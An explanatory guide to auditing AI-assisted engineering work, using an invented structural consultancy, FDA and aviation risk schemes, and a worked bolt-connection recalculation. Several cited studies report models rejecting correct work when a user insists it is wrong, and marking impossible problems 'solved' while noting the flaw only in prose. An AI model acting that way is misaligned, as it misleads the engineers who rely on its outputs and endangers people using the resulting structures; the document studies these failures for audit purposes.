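# Auditing AI-assisted engineering and research: methods, limits and accountability

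## What an audit of AI-assisted technical work examines

Engineers and researchers now use AI systems to draft calculations, designs, computer code, operating procedures and scientific results. Other people then act on these drafts, for example when they build floors or run chemical plants. An audit of such work systematically checks a stated claim against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that the auditor reports to whoever relies on the work. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done something similar, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

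### The parts of an audit

A widely used definition, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Criteria are requirements, such as a design code, a contract, a law or the firm's own procedures. Evidence means records, statements of fact and other information that a second person could verify. ISO expects auditors to work mostly from samples because their time is limited, and says that confidence in their conclusions should depend on the quality of the sampling. Each comparison of evidence with a criterion yields a finding of conformity or nonconformity, and the auditor reaches a conclusion only after weighing all the findings against the purpose of the audit.

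That definition suits management systems, where the audit starts from a list of requirements. An audit of technical work more often starts from a claim that somebody has made. Brundage and colleagues therefore distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties, and they include both in an audit. Nobody can audit a claim as vague as "our AI is reliable", so the claim needs to be one that evidence can contradict, such as "every connection calculation we issue complies with the design code".

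### An invented consultancy

Suppose an ordinary structural engineering consultancy makes that second claim. Its AI assistant drafts 4,000 steel-connection calculations a year, about 16 every working day, and an engineer reads and signs each one. The assistant is the consultancy's own software built around a supplier's language model. The consultancy has only black-box access to the model, meaning it can only send text and get text back through the supplier's interface.

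A connection is the set of bolts, welds and plates that joins one steel member to another, such as a beam to a column. The calculation has to show that no part of it will fail under the design forces and that the joint is as stiff as the rest of the design assumes. Stiffness is easy to overlook. For a beam of span L under a uniform load w, the bending moment at midspan is wL²/24 if the end connections hold the ends completely rigid and wL²/8 if they let the ends rotate freely. The midspan moment can therefore triple if the designer assumes rigid joints and they turn out to be flexible. People also make these mistakes without AI. In The Structural Engineer's *Errors in steelwork connection design risk unsafe beam sagging moments* (2025), the safety-reporting scheme CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) described problems that an engineer found while reviewing designs for moment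 connections, which are meant to resist bending.

### What an audit is not

A benchmark test runs a model on a fixed set of problems with known answers and reports a score. It has criteria and evidence, but its claim is about the problem set, and no decision about a particular building depends on it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up many roofs. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 97.0%. The study then showed each model a correct worked solution with a scripted message from a student who insisted it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, and accuracy only partly predicted these rates. The study did not include a comparison with a neutrally worded question, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency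 to find fault. Either way, the consultancy could have learned little from the accuracy score about what happens when one of its engineers questions a sound draft.

In peer review, experts judge whether a paper's methods and reasoning hold up. They usually work from the manuscript, seldom repeat the work, and have wide discretion about what counts as good enough. Certification formally states that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. An audit often supplies its basis, but the certificate remains after the audited conditions have changed. A regulator's inspection may look just like an audit to those involved, but an inspector has the legal power to demand records and penalise a refusal.

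### Who audits whom

Auditors classify audits by the relationship between the auditor and the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, an interested party, typically a customer, examines its supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the organisation. ISO includes certification, statutory and regulatory audits in this third category.

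A quality manager at the consultancy who rechecks fifty of its signed calculations conducts a first-party audit. A building contractor who sends an engineer to do the same, as a customer of the consultancy, conducts a second-party audit. An outside firm with no stake in the consultancy or its customers conducts a third-party audit. The consultancy would also conduct a second-party audit if it examined the company that supplies its model, since it is that company's customer, though a small engineering firm has little leverage to insist on one.

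Internal audits have a credibility problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes it partly to differences in how organisations run them and partly to how rarely organisations share the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams have the advantage of knowing their own systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and fresh perspectives. An internal audit can be excellent evidence for the firm's own managers but weak evidence for anyone else. ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they examine where practicable, but acknowledges that small organisations may not manage this. For example, in an office with two engineers, the person who checks a calculation may well have helped to write it.

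### How a language model differs from other engineering software

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text. It writes an answer by computing a probability for each possible next fragment, selecting one, appending it and repeating the step until the answer is complete. Recent models generate long stretches of working before they answer, and they can call a calculator or an analysis program if a developer has connected one. Without such a tool, a model generates the numbers in a bolt check in the same way as the sentences around them, so a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. The error may well lie outside the arithmetic. *Toward Engineering AGI*, a 2025 benchmark of engineering design, puts purely computational errors at 9% or less and lists missing domain knowledge and violated design constraints among the other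 kinds of failure. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic would miss those.

Conventional engineering software is easier to check. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports checking an ordinary calculation engine on ten standard cases. Its results were within 1% of the textbook solution for simple beams and within 2–3% of an independent program for continuous beams, trusses and frames. Such a check stays valid because ordinary software normally returns the same result for the same input until somebody edits it. The software can still be wrong. CROSS, in The Structural Engineer's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026), reported a steel section with erroneous data in a program's database. But an error like that affects every user who selects the section in the same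 way each time, and one correction removes it.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually selects each fragment of text partly by chance. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer version. Even if the model stays the same, Brundage and colleagues note that a revised standing instruction, a new tool or a different rule for routing requests can change what the system does, which they call configuration drift. The Frontier Model Forum adds that small changes in a question's wording can shift results, and that an outsider who wants to replicate a test may need a near-identical version of the model, which is often hard to get.

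### Output, model, workflow, organisation

An audit of AI-assisted technical work can examine any of four things: a single output, such as the calculation for one joint; the model that drafted it; the workflow of people and software that drafts pass through before they are signed; or the organisation that decides which tools to use and who checks them. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed a similar scheme with three layers (governance, model and application) and argued that audits of these layers give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Technical work also needs audits of single outputs, because a contractor builds from one calculation, which may be wrong even if the model is accurate on average.

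One correct output is weak evidence that a model is reliable, because a mediocre model also usually produces correct outputs. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) reports a test of the open model Llama-3.3 70B on simple beam problems, with 500 independent runs for each position of the load. With a single point load, average reliability was 87.1%, so about one run in eight went wrong, and reliability fell as the loading became more complex. An auditor who looked at one run would probably have seen a correct answer. Llama-3.3 70B is old and current models do far better on beams, but one correct answer is still no better evidence that the next will be correct.

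For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a single given value or assumption changed to make the situation physically impossible. Every reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". In one family of problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push but not pull, and its left end must lift by about 3.5 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the end moving down. Claude Fable 5.1, which had solved all 52 of the study's standard problems, wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the problem, set it aside, worked out the lift-off and returned the status "solved".

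Three recent models together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies named the flaw in their text, and 11 went on to answer a corrected problem. AI raters classified the replies without human validation, though separate numerical checks supported the count of corrected answers. If the software that processes the replies reads only the status field, the engineer never sees the warning. Three other models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems, so using a better model makes such failures less common. How the question is asked also matters. When Yang and Wang offered four models the word "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name the defect, rejection rose significantly in three, but success on the sound problems fell in three.

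Suppose an auditor examines the consultancy's steel team and finds that the software relays every warning and the engineers recalculate every joint. Meanwhile, the foundations team pastes soil loads into a general chatbot and keeps no record. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of taking a true finding about the most visible system to represent the whole company. The steel team's success also doesn't show that the model is good, because careful checking can keep a poor model from causing harm.

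The *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* for firms that adopt AI recommends a written policy, a named AI lead and a channel for reporting concerns, including anonymous ones. A consultancy could have all of these in place, and its drafts could still get worse on the day its supplier switches to a new model version.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of inference abstraction error, which means treating a partial unit of analysis as if it settled the question about the whole. Their remedy is to audit the whole company, but they apply it only to companies that develop the most capable models, not to firms like the consultancy that use models built by others. They also hold that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. This seems too strong for the consultancy's claim that its calculations comply with the code. If a separate,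 well-tested program recalculated every joint before signature, that claim could stand whatever the model was like. The condition matters more for anything nobody recalculates, such as whether the assistant picked the right load case.

### The auditor's questions

The consultancy's auditor has to work through the following questions in roughly this order, because the later ones can't be usefully answered until the earlier ones have been.

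1. What exactly does the consultancy claim, for which task, and which decision rests on the output? (The task and the decision together make up the context of use.)
2. What happens if a calculation is wrong, and how strict must the audit be as a result?
3. What would make a calculation correct, and do the drafts meet that test?
4. How many of the 4,000 must the auditor check, and what may anyone conclude from the number of errors found?
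5. When a draft is wrong, does the engineer who signs it notice?
6. What can the auditor learn about the model through the supplier's interface, and which of the supplier's statements about it can anyone confirm?
7. What conclusion does the evidence support, with what stated grade of confidence, and which change to the model or the workflow would end its validity?
8. Who chose and paid the auditor, what does the law demand, and who answers for it if a signed connection fails?

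## Deciding how strict the audit must be

An engineer might ask the consultancy's assistant which clause of the design code governs a bolt close to the edge of a plate. The assistant might draft a whole calculation that somebody then reworks from the beginning, or the consultancy might let it issue calculations that nobody reworks. The model is the same each time, but its mistakes have very different chances of reaching a building. An auditor therefore can't set the strictness of the audit by examining the model alone. The auditor grades the context of use, which is the task and the decision together.

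Medicines regulators already accept other kinds of evidence for particular uses rather than in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of alternatives to animal testing that have featured in its reviews. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the agency cautions that a method listed there is not generally approved. By the same logic, evidence that a model drafts beam connections well does not show that it can be trusted with column bases.

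### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA said when it announced the guidance that it had drawn partly on its experience with more than 500 submissions containing AI components since 2016. It took the main ideas of the first three steps of its scheme from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so the scheme transfers fairly easily to structural work.

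**Step 1** is to state the question that the model will help to answer. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours under inpatient observation. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home after dosing, so its question is which participants are low-risk.

**Step 2** is to define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence bears on the question. In the hospital case the model alone sorts the participants. In the FDA's other case, a manufacturer uses an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, but staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch.

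**Step 3** is to grade the risk, which has two components. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the answer is wrong, judged by its severity and probability. The company rates each independently, and the risk rises as either rises. The hospital case has high influence and high consequence, so the risk is high. The vial case is medium risk. Its consequence is also high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors, but the FDA rates the model's influence as low because staff measure the samples.

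The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence as if the model played no part in the decision. A human check can therefore lower the influence rating but never the consequence rating, which stops a company from counting the same safeguard twice.

The low influence rating in the vial case seems too low. Measuring a sample will reveal a filling machine that has drifted, because drift affects many vials. It will probably miss a single underfilled vial, and the camera is the only other check on that vial. So sampling reduces a model's influence only if its faults recur across many items. Some of a language model's faults do, for instance when it misreads a template that the consultancy uses every day. Others are isolated, and for those, rechecking one joint in twenty barely reduces the model's influence over the other nineteen.

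**Step 4** is to plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use. The FDA may ask for very little about a low-risk model but everything on its list for a high-risk one. That list includes the model's architecture, the training data and how people labelled them, the training method, and performance on independent test data with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the company should test the person and the model together.

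**Step 5** is to carry out the plan, and **step 6** is to report the results along with any departures from the plan.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use.

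The FDA expects companies to monitor a model that stays in use after a successful assessment, and to repeat parts of the assessment when a change affects the model's performance.

Step 4 fits a drug company that trained its own model to sort patients. The consultancy rents a model and can't describe its training data. It can provide test results, but only the supplier has the rest of the information on the FDA's list. If the consultancy's use of the assistant turned out to be high-risk, the practical remedy would usually be the first one in step 7, making less depend on the model.

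### What the FDA leaves out, and whether the draft is final

The FDA excludes AI in drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, such as help with internal workflows or writing a submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Under a similar condition, the consultancy couldn't exempt its assistant by calling it a drafting aid, because the drafts contain the bolt sizes that a contractor will order.

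The FDA's page for the guidance still carried the words "Not for implementation" in June 2026, and no final version had appeared by late November. Turnover at the agency may be slowing the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left. The article quoted Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, as saying that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide effort. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority.

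Even a final version would only recommend. The FDA uses "should" in its guidance for suggestions, and a company may take another route that satisfies the law. The underlying idea looks secure, though. In January 2026 the agency and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), set out ten joint principles in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, and these include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. (Anyone searching for these documents should know that the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

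Existing law applies in the meantime. The FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI-written production documents without adequate review (BioSpace, *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*).

### Tool qualification

Engineers had to decide how far to trust software long before language models existed. They developed tool qualification, in which a team provides the evidence a safety standard requires before relying on a tool's output without a full check.

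Car makers follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. For each software tool, the team makes two ratings:

- Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if a malfunction could neither put an error into a safety-related part nor fail to reveal one. Otherwise it is TI2.
- Tool error detection (TD) is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 in every other case.

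The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1 with TD1 detection, TCL2 with TD2 and TCL3 with TD3. The name is confusing because TCL1 requires the least confidence in the tool. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods: showing a record of successful use, assessing how the supplier developed the tool, testing the tool to validate it, or using a tool developed to a safety standard. The last two carry more weight when the vehicle function is more dangerous.

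Aircraft software teams follow DO-178C and its companion for tools, DO-330. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The required TQL depends on what the tool could get wrong and on how severe a failure of the aircraft software would be, rated from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor).

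A tool that writes part of the flight software could insert an error, so it needs TQL-1 for level A software and TQL-4 for level D. A tool that only checks the software could miss an error but not create one, so TQL-5 is enough at every level. But if the team also uses a checking tool's results to justify skipping some other work, that tool needs TQL-4 for levels A and B.

Both schemes demand less of a tool when its output is independently checked. A car maker that recomputes everything a tool produces may be able to claim TD1 and avoid qualifying the tool, however bad it is. The same could apply to a general-purpose language model, and difficulties would arise only if someone wanted to rely on its output without recomputing it.

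None of the four ISO 26262 methods then works well. A record of successful use counts only if the tool and its use have stayed much the same, and a supplier may replace its model several times a year. The consultancy can't inspect how the supplier developed the model, and suppliers did not develop the big general-purpose models under a functional-safety process. Testing is possible, but it requires a specification, and nobody has written one for a program that accepts any text and may return any text.

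The detection rating is also hard to assign. To justify TD1, a team lists the ways a tool could malfunction and shows how it would notice each one. For a compiler, this list is long but manageable. A language model might misread a drawing, invent a clause, or leave out the load case that governs the design, and the team can't be confident that its list is complete.

A consultancy can reduce how much it has to audit by requiring the assistant to fill in a fixed template that conventional software checks. It would still need evidence about the choices that the template doesn't capture.

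Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a different approach in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Because nobody can exhaustively test such a device, the agency is considering an examination modelled on how clinicians qualify. The device would face benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety behaviour, then confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The analogy with clinicians is weak because a hospital can assume that a doctor is the same person who passed the examination, whereas a model would have to be examined again each time its supplier updated it.

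### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines manufacture

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI partly by how much it does without a person. At level 1 the AI assists a human, at level 2 the human and the AI work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts with little or no supervision. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance on machine learning at levels 1 and 2. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning (training with and without labelled answers) but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Developers usually train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so the guidance suits these models poorly.

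In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on AI trustworthiness, a step towards formal rules, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it, so an auditor should check its status before using it as a criterion. DO-330 remains more relevant to an assistant that helps write flight software, because such an assistant is a development tool.

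The nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. It suggests grading each application by how autonomous the AI is and the consequences if it fails, and relies heavily on existing nuclear engineering practices. The paper sets out principles but creates no new requirements, so American plant operators must still satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's existing rules, and British operators must still give the Office for Nuclear Regulation a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

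An assistant that only writes drafts has little autonomy, because a person takes every action, but it can still have a lot of influence. If that person signs whatever it writes, the assistant effectively makes the decision. An auditor who graded the consultancy's assistant by autonomy would probably rate it too low, so the FDA's measure is better here.

The strictest position on language models comes from medicines manufacturing. In 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectors, consulted on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The draft covers only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality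 or data integrity.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the EMA expected a final document by the end of the year. The final version may not keep the draft's exclusion of language models. When the EMA announced an expert workshop for the summer of 2026, it noted that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing them, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the agency was reassessing its position.

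A model that always gives the same output for the same input is easier to test, and an auditor can reproduce its results. But requiring this is a rather crude test of safety, because such a model can still give the same wrong answer every time, and its answer may change when a user rewords the question.

The draft's treatment of human review would be more useful to the consultancy. A manufacturer may test a model less if a person makes the final decision. It must then include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor how consistently the person works, as it would for any other manual process. Depending on how critical the work is, the person may have to review every output. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure how well its staff did the job before.

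Sachin Bhandari, the compliance consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes how reviewers missed a breach of the context of use. A client's AI tool proposed a risk grade for each manufacturing deviation, and the quality team approved the grades one at a time. Each grade looked plausible. When the client compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had graded all of one site's deviations medium or low, although some were high-risk. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

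### Grading the consultancy's assistant

None of these schemes binds a structural engineering consultancy, but its auditor can borrow their reasoning. The first step is to word the question as whether a contractor may build the joint, since that is the decision that matters. The consequence of a wrong answer is then high in every case, because a failed connection can bring down a floor. If the consultancy says that the assistant only answers "which clause covers edge distance?", a wrong answer sounds harmless.

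**Searching the code.** The assistant suggests clauses, and the engineer opens the code and does the calculation. The engineer will probably notice a wrong clause on reading it, but has nothing to read if the assistant leaves out a relevant one. To catch omissions, the consultancy can give engineers a list, written without the assistant, of every check a connection needs. The model's influence is then low and the risk medium, and the auditor can concentrate on whether engineers use the list. Without the list, the influence is higher than it looks, and the auditor should also test the assistant on questions whose complete answers are already known.

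Suppose an assistant drafts 4,000 joint calculations, a separate program recalculates every joint from the original drawings and loads, and an engineer confirms the load cases and the assumed stiffness. The assistant's influence is low, the risk is medium, and a car maker would probably claim TD1 and skip qualification of the assistant. The auditor must instead examine the recheck strictly, with evidence that the program is correct, that it takes its inputs from the drawings and not from the draft, and that it ran on all 4,000 calculations. A partial recheck counts only for the parts it covers. If nobody confirms the load cases, the assistant's influence over them is as high as if there were no recheck.

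When the consultancy issues a calculation that nobody rechecks, the assistant's influence and the consequence of an error are both high. In car-industry terms the assistant is TCL3, and an aircraft software team would have to qualify a comparable tool to TQL-1 if its output went into level A software. The auditor would want everything in the FDA's step 4, most of which the consultancy can't get. Testing alone would have to show a very low error rate, and the consultancy would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. If one draft in a hundred were wrong, 40 faulty calculations would go out each year without a recheck, and two with a recheck that caught 95% of them. The reasonable finding is that this context of use is not acceptable on the available evidence, and that the consultancy should restore the recheck.

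| Use of the assistant | Influence | Risk | Where the audit effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the code; engineer works from an independent list | Low | Medium | Whether engineers follow the list |
| Drafts; everything rechecked independently | Low | Medium | The recheck: its correctness, inputs and coverage |
| Issues; nothing rechecked | High | High | The assistant itself, to a standard it probably can't meet |

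The table does not cover the consultancy's present practice, in which the engineer who signs each draft reads the calculations but does not redo them. The consultancy has never measured how many errors these readers catch, so the auditor has no basis for counting the reading as a recheck, rating influence as low and grading the risk as medium. Until the consultancy measures this, the cautious course is to audit the signed drafts as if nobody had rechecked them.

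## Checking calculations, code and designs

The auditor has no basis yet for trusting the engineers who read the consultancy's drafts, and can't inspect the model. But the auditor can still check the drafts, because whether four bolts are strong enough for a joint doesn't depend on who wrote the calculation. The checks range from quick comparisons, which find only gross errors, to formal proofs that cover every input a program might receive. How many of the 4,000 drafts to check is a separate, statistical question.

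### Plausibility against standard results

A plausibility check compares a result with a rough estimate or a textbook case. For example, soil pressure on a retaining wall grows with depth, so the bending moment at the foot rises with the cube of the wall's height. Raising the wall from 1.1 m to 1.2 m multiplies the moment by (1.2/1.1)³, an increase of 30%. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* gives the same figure in its commentary on a retaining wall whose 40 pages of calculations it regards as quantity over quality. An engineer who knows the cube rule can check the most important number in those 40 pages in about a minute.

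CROSS, the confidential safety-reporting scheme, has published several cases in which nobody checked the software's output adequately. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, describes a house that needed a concrete slab at first-floor level to carry misaligned walls. To save time, the designers modelled the masonry walls as slim concrete ones. The software therefore treated the walls as stiff beams that helped to hold up the slab, and it underestimated both the deflection and the reinforcement needed. The slab was built with less than half the reinforcement it needed, cracked, and required significant strengthening. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or arranged an independent review. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* comments on the same case that safety requires a simplified check of every model output. Such a check can find an error of more than a factor of two.

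The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a building control officer who spotted a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in the design software. In another case, drawings generated from a computer model of an eight-storey building omitted several columns, and the omission reached construction. Reporting to CROSS is voluntary, so these cases aren't evidence of how often such errors occur. Both involve conventional software, but people accepted an output because it looked finished, and they can make the same mistake with language models.

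A plausibility check can't find errors smaller than the likely error in the estimate behind it. It can also miss a wrong method that gets one number nearly right. Yang and Wang set a family of problems about a shallow curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through when pressed in the middle. In one example, a common textbook shortcut gives the critical force to within 0.3% but is wrong by 68% on the moment at the clamps, so a reviewer who compared only the forces would approve it.

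### A connection worked by hand

Suppose the assistant drafts a fin-plate connection. The fabricator welds a plate to the face of a column, and four M20 bolts in a vertical line, 70 mm apart, fix the web of the beam to the plate. The beam delivers a load of 280 kN. Under Eurocode 3, the European design code for steel, a grade 8.8 bolt of this size with its thread in the shear plane can resist 0.6 × 800 × 245 / 1.25 = 94,080 N, or 94.1 kN. (Here 800 N/mm² is the bolt's tensile strength, 245 mm² its area at the thread and 1.25 a safety factor.)

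Each bolt takes a quarter of the load, 70 kN, vertically. The bolts are a distance e from the column face, so the load also twists the group with a moment M = 280 kN × e. The resulting horizontal force is largest on the two outer bolts, which are 105 mm from the middle of the group. Each takes M × 105 / Σy², where Σy² is the sum of the squared distances of all four bolts from the middle, 2 × (35² + 105²) = 24,500 mm². The vertical and horizontal forces act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras.

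The draft uses e = 50 mm, the distance from the end of the beam to the bolts. The drawing also shows a 10 mm gap between the end of the beam and the column, which lets the erectors swing the beam into place. The correct value of e includes this gap, so it is 60 mm.

| | Assistant's draft | Recalculation from the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance e | 50 mm | 60 mm |
| Moment on the bolt group | 14.0 kNm | 16.8 kNm |
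| Vertical force per bolt | 70.0 kN | 70.0 kN |
| Horizontal force on an outer bolt | 60.0 kN | 72.0 kN |
| Combined force on an outer bolt | 92.2 kN | 100.4 kN |
| Resistance of one bolt | 94.1 kN | 94.1 kN |
| Result | Passes at 98% | Fails at 107% |

A reviewer checking for plausibility divides 280 kN by four bolts, gets 70 kN, allows something for the twist and finds 92 kN believable. The formula and the arithmetic are right, and the mistake changes the answer by only 8%, but it is easy to find by recalculation. A fifth bolt at the same spacing would reduce the force to 73.8 kN.

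The safety factors mean that this joint would probably stand up anyway. But the consultancy claims that every calculation complies with the code, and this one doesn't. (A full check would also cover the plate, the weld and the bolt holes.)

### What makes a recalculation independent

The recalculation caught the draft's error because the auditor took the dimension from the drawing. If the auditor had entered the draft's 50 mm instead, even the best software would have returned 92.2 kN and appeared to confirm the draft.

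Errors can come from the method as well as the inputs. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301* concerns slabs that support columns out of line with the columns below. The reporter's firm had seen designers take the column loads from a computer analysis and enter them in spreadsheets meant only for slabs under a uniform load. A second engineer who used the same spreadsheet would repeat the mistake.

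Yang and Wang solved each of their own problems by two separate numerical methods and kept it only if the answers agreed to one part in a million. They then used a third program, OpenSees, to check three of their five harder families of problems. Both of their methods implement the same equations, so the agreement shows that they solved those equations correctly, but not whether the equations describe a real beam. In the case of the house slab, even a perfect solution of the designers' model would have been wrong, because the model included stiff concrete walls.

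When a recalculation disagrees with a draft, the auditor has to find out which one is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers that physics benchmarks had marked as errors. In 63% of the cases they audited, the benchmark's own material was at fault. An auditor who counted every mismatch as a nonconformity could report a failure rate that included the auditor's own mistakes.

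### The Institution of Structural Engineers' advice

The Institution of Structural Engineers, a professional body based in London, covers language models in a companion to its guidance on engineering software, *Calculation models*. It advises engineers to treat a language model like an inexperienced junior, break the task into steps, and ask for clause and equation numbers that they can look up in the code. They should ask the model only for the procedure and have a person do the calculation, because models "are not capable of reliably performing calculations". The person who used the model is responsible for the quality of the work.

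The Institution of Structural Engineers strongly discourages using AI models as independent checkers and wants a competent chartered or licensed engineer to do the checking. The UK's standard for trunk roads requires separate people, processes and tools for two categories of check. For these checks, the design team should record which model it used, and the checker should avoid any tool built on the same model. Identifying the underlying model takes some enquiry, because many company tools are wrappers around a few commercial models.

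IStructE's advice on calculation dates from about June 2025 and is partly supported by ChatGPT's answer to a question about its own reliability, which is weak evidence. By autumn 2026 the advice was out of date for the best models on well-defined problems. Yang and Wang tested models without tools or internet access. Four of the 13 models that attempted the 52 standard mechanics problems solved them all, and GPT-6 Astra also solved all 25 harder problems in each of three runs.

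Other models were less dependable. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of the 25 harder problems at least once in three runs, but only 16 of them every time. Two of the 14 models solved none. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang retested it about a day later. The prompt and the model's reported name had not changed, and the data do not show whether the supplier had altered the model or its answers vary that much.

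All of these problems came as complete written statements with no drawings. In the fin-plate example, the 10 mm gap appears only on a drawing, and a model that isn't given the drawing will do the calculation for the wrong joint. So IStructE's instruction to keep a person in charge of the calculation still seems sensible, though now more to check the inputs and assumptions than the arithmetic.

IStructE advises engineers to challenge a model's answer and ask it to correct itself. Looking up the relevant clause is a safer test, because Apostolakis and colleagues found that models sometimes reject correct work when a user insists that it is wrong.

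The rule about different underlying models is sound, though it may not be enough, because two suppliers' models can share the same mistake.

### Testing code that a model wrote

The consultancy could ask the assistant to write a program that calculates fin plates, then use it for every such joint. The auditor would then have one program to check instead of many separate drafts. They would still have to establish that the program is correct, and two studies from April 2026 show that running successfully is weak evidence of that.

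*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write scripts to analyse 20 building frames from written descriptions, with ten runs per frame for each of three programs. A script counted as correct only if its force diagrams matched a reference solution. In OpenSees, 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts ran but only 18% were correct, so roughly two in three of those that ran gave wrong forces. One script placed a beam across a bay that should have had fewer storeys. Gemini 3 Pro's scripts were correct 79% of the time, and all of those that ran were correct.

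Neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro produced a usable file for the two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS, but the failure was obvious because the files would not load. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A system that Geng and colleagues built from several smaller models, each with a narrow task, averaged 98% to 100%, though only on rectangular frames described in a fixed format.

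The other study, on site safety, is Uddin (2026). *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* had three models write 450 scripts for tasks such as checking trenches, scaffolds and fall clearances under US rules. Of the 384 that ran, 45.3% got the safety rules wrong. Another AI model graded the scripts. Two software developers graded 90 of them and agreed closely with it, but Uddin does not describe the developers as safety specialists. The three models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were small and already old, so the 45.3% figure does not show how often current models make these errors.

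Uddin also reports that the models invented missing values in 65% to 87% of scripts, depending on who was described as asking. These figures deserve little weight because Uddin instructed the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing.

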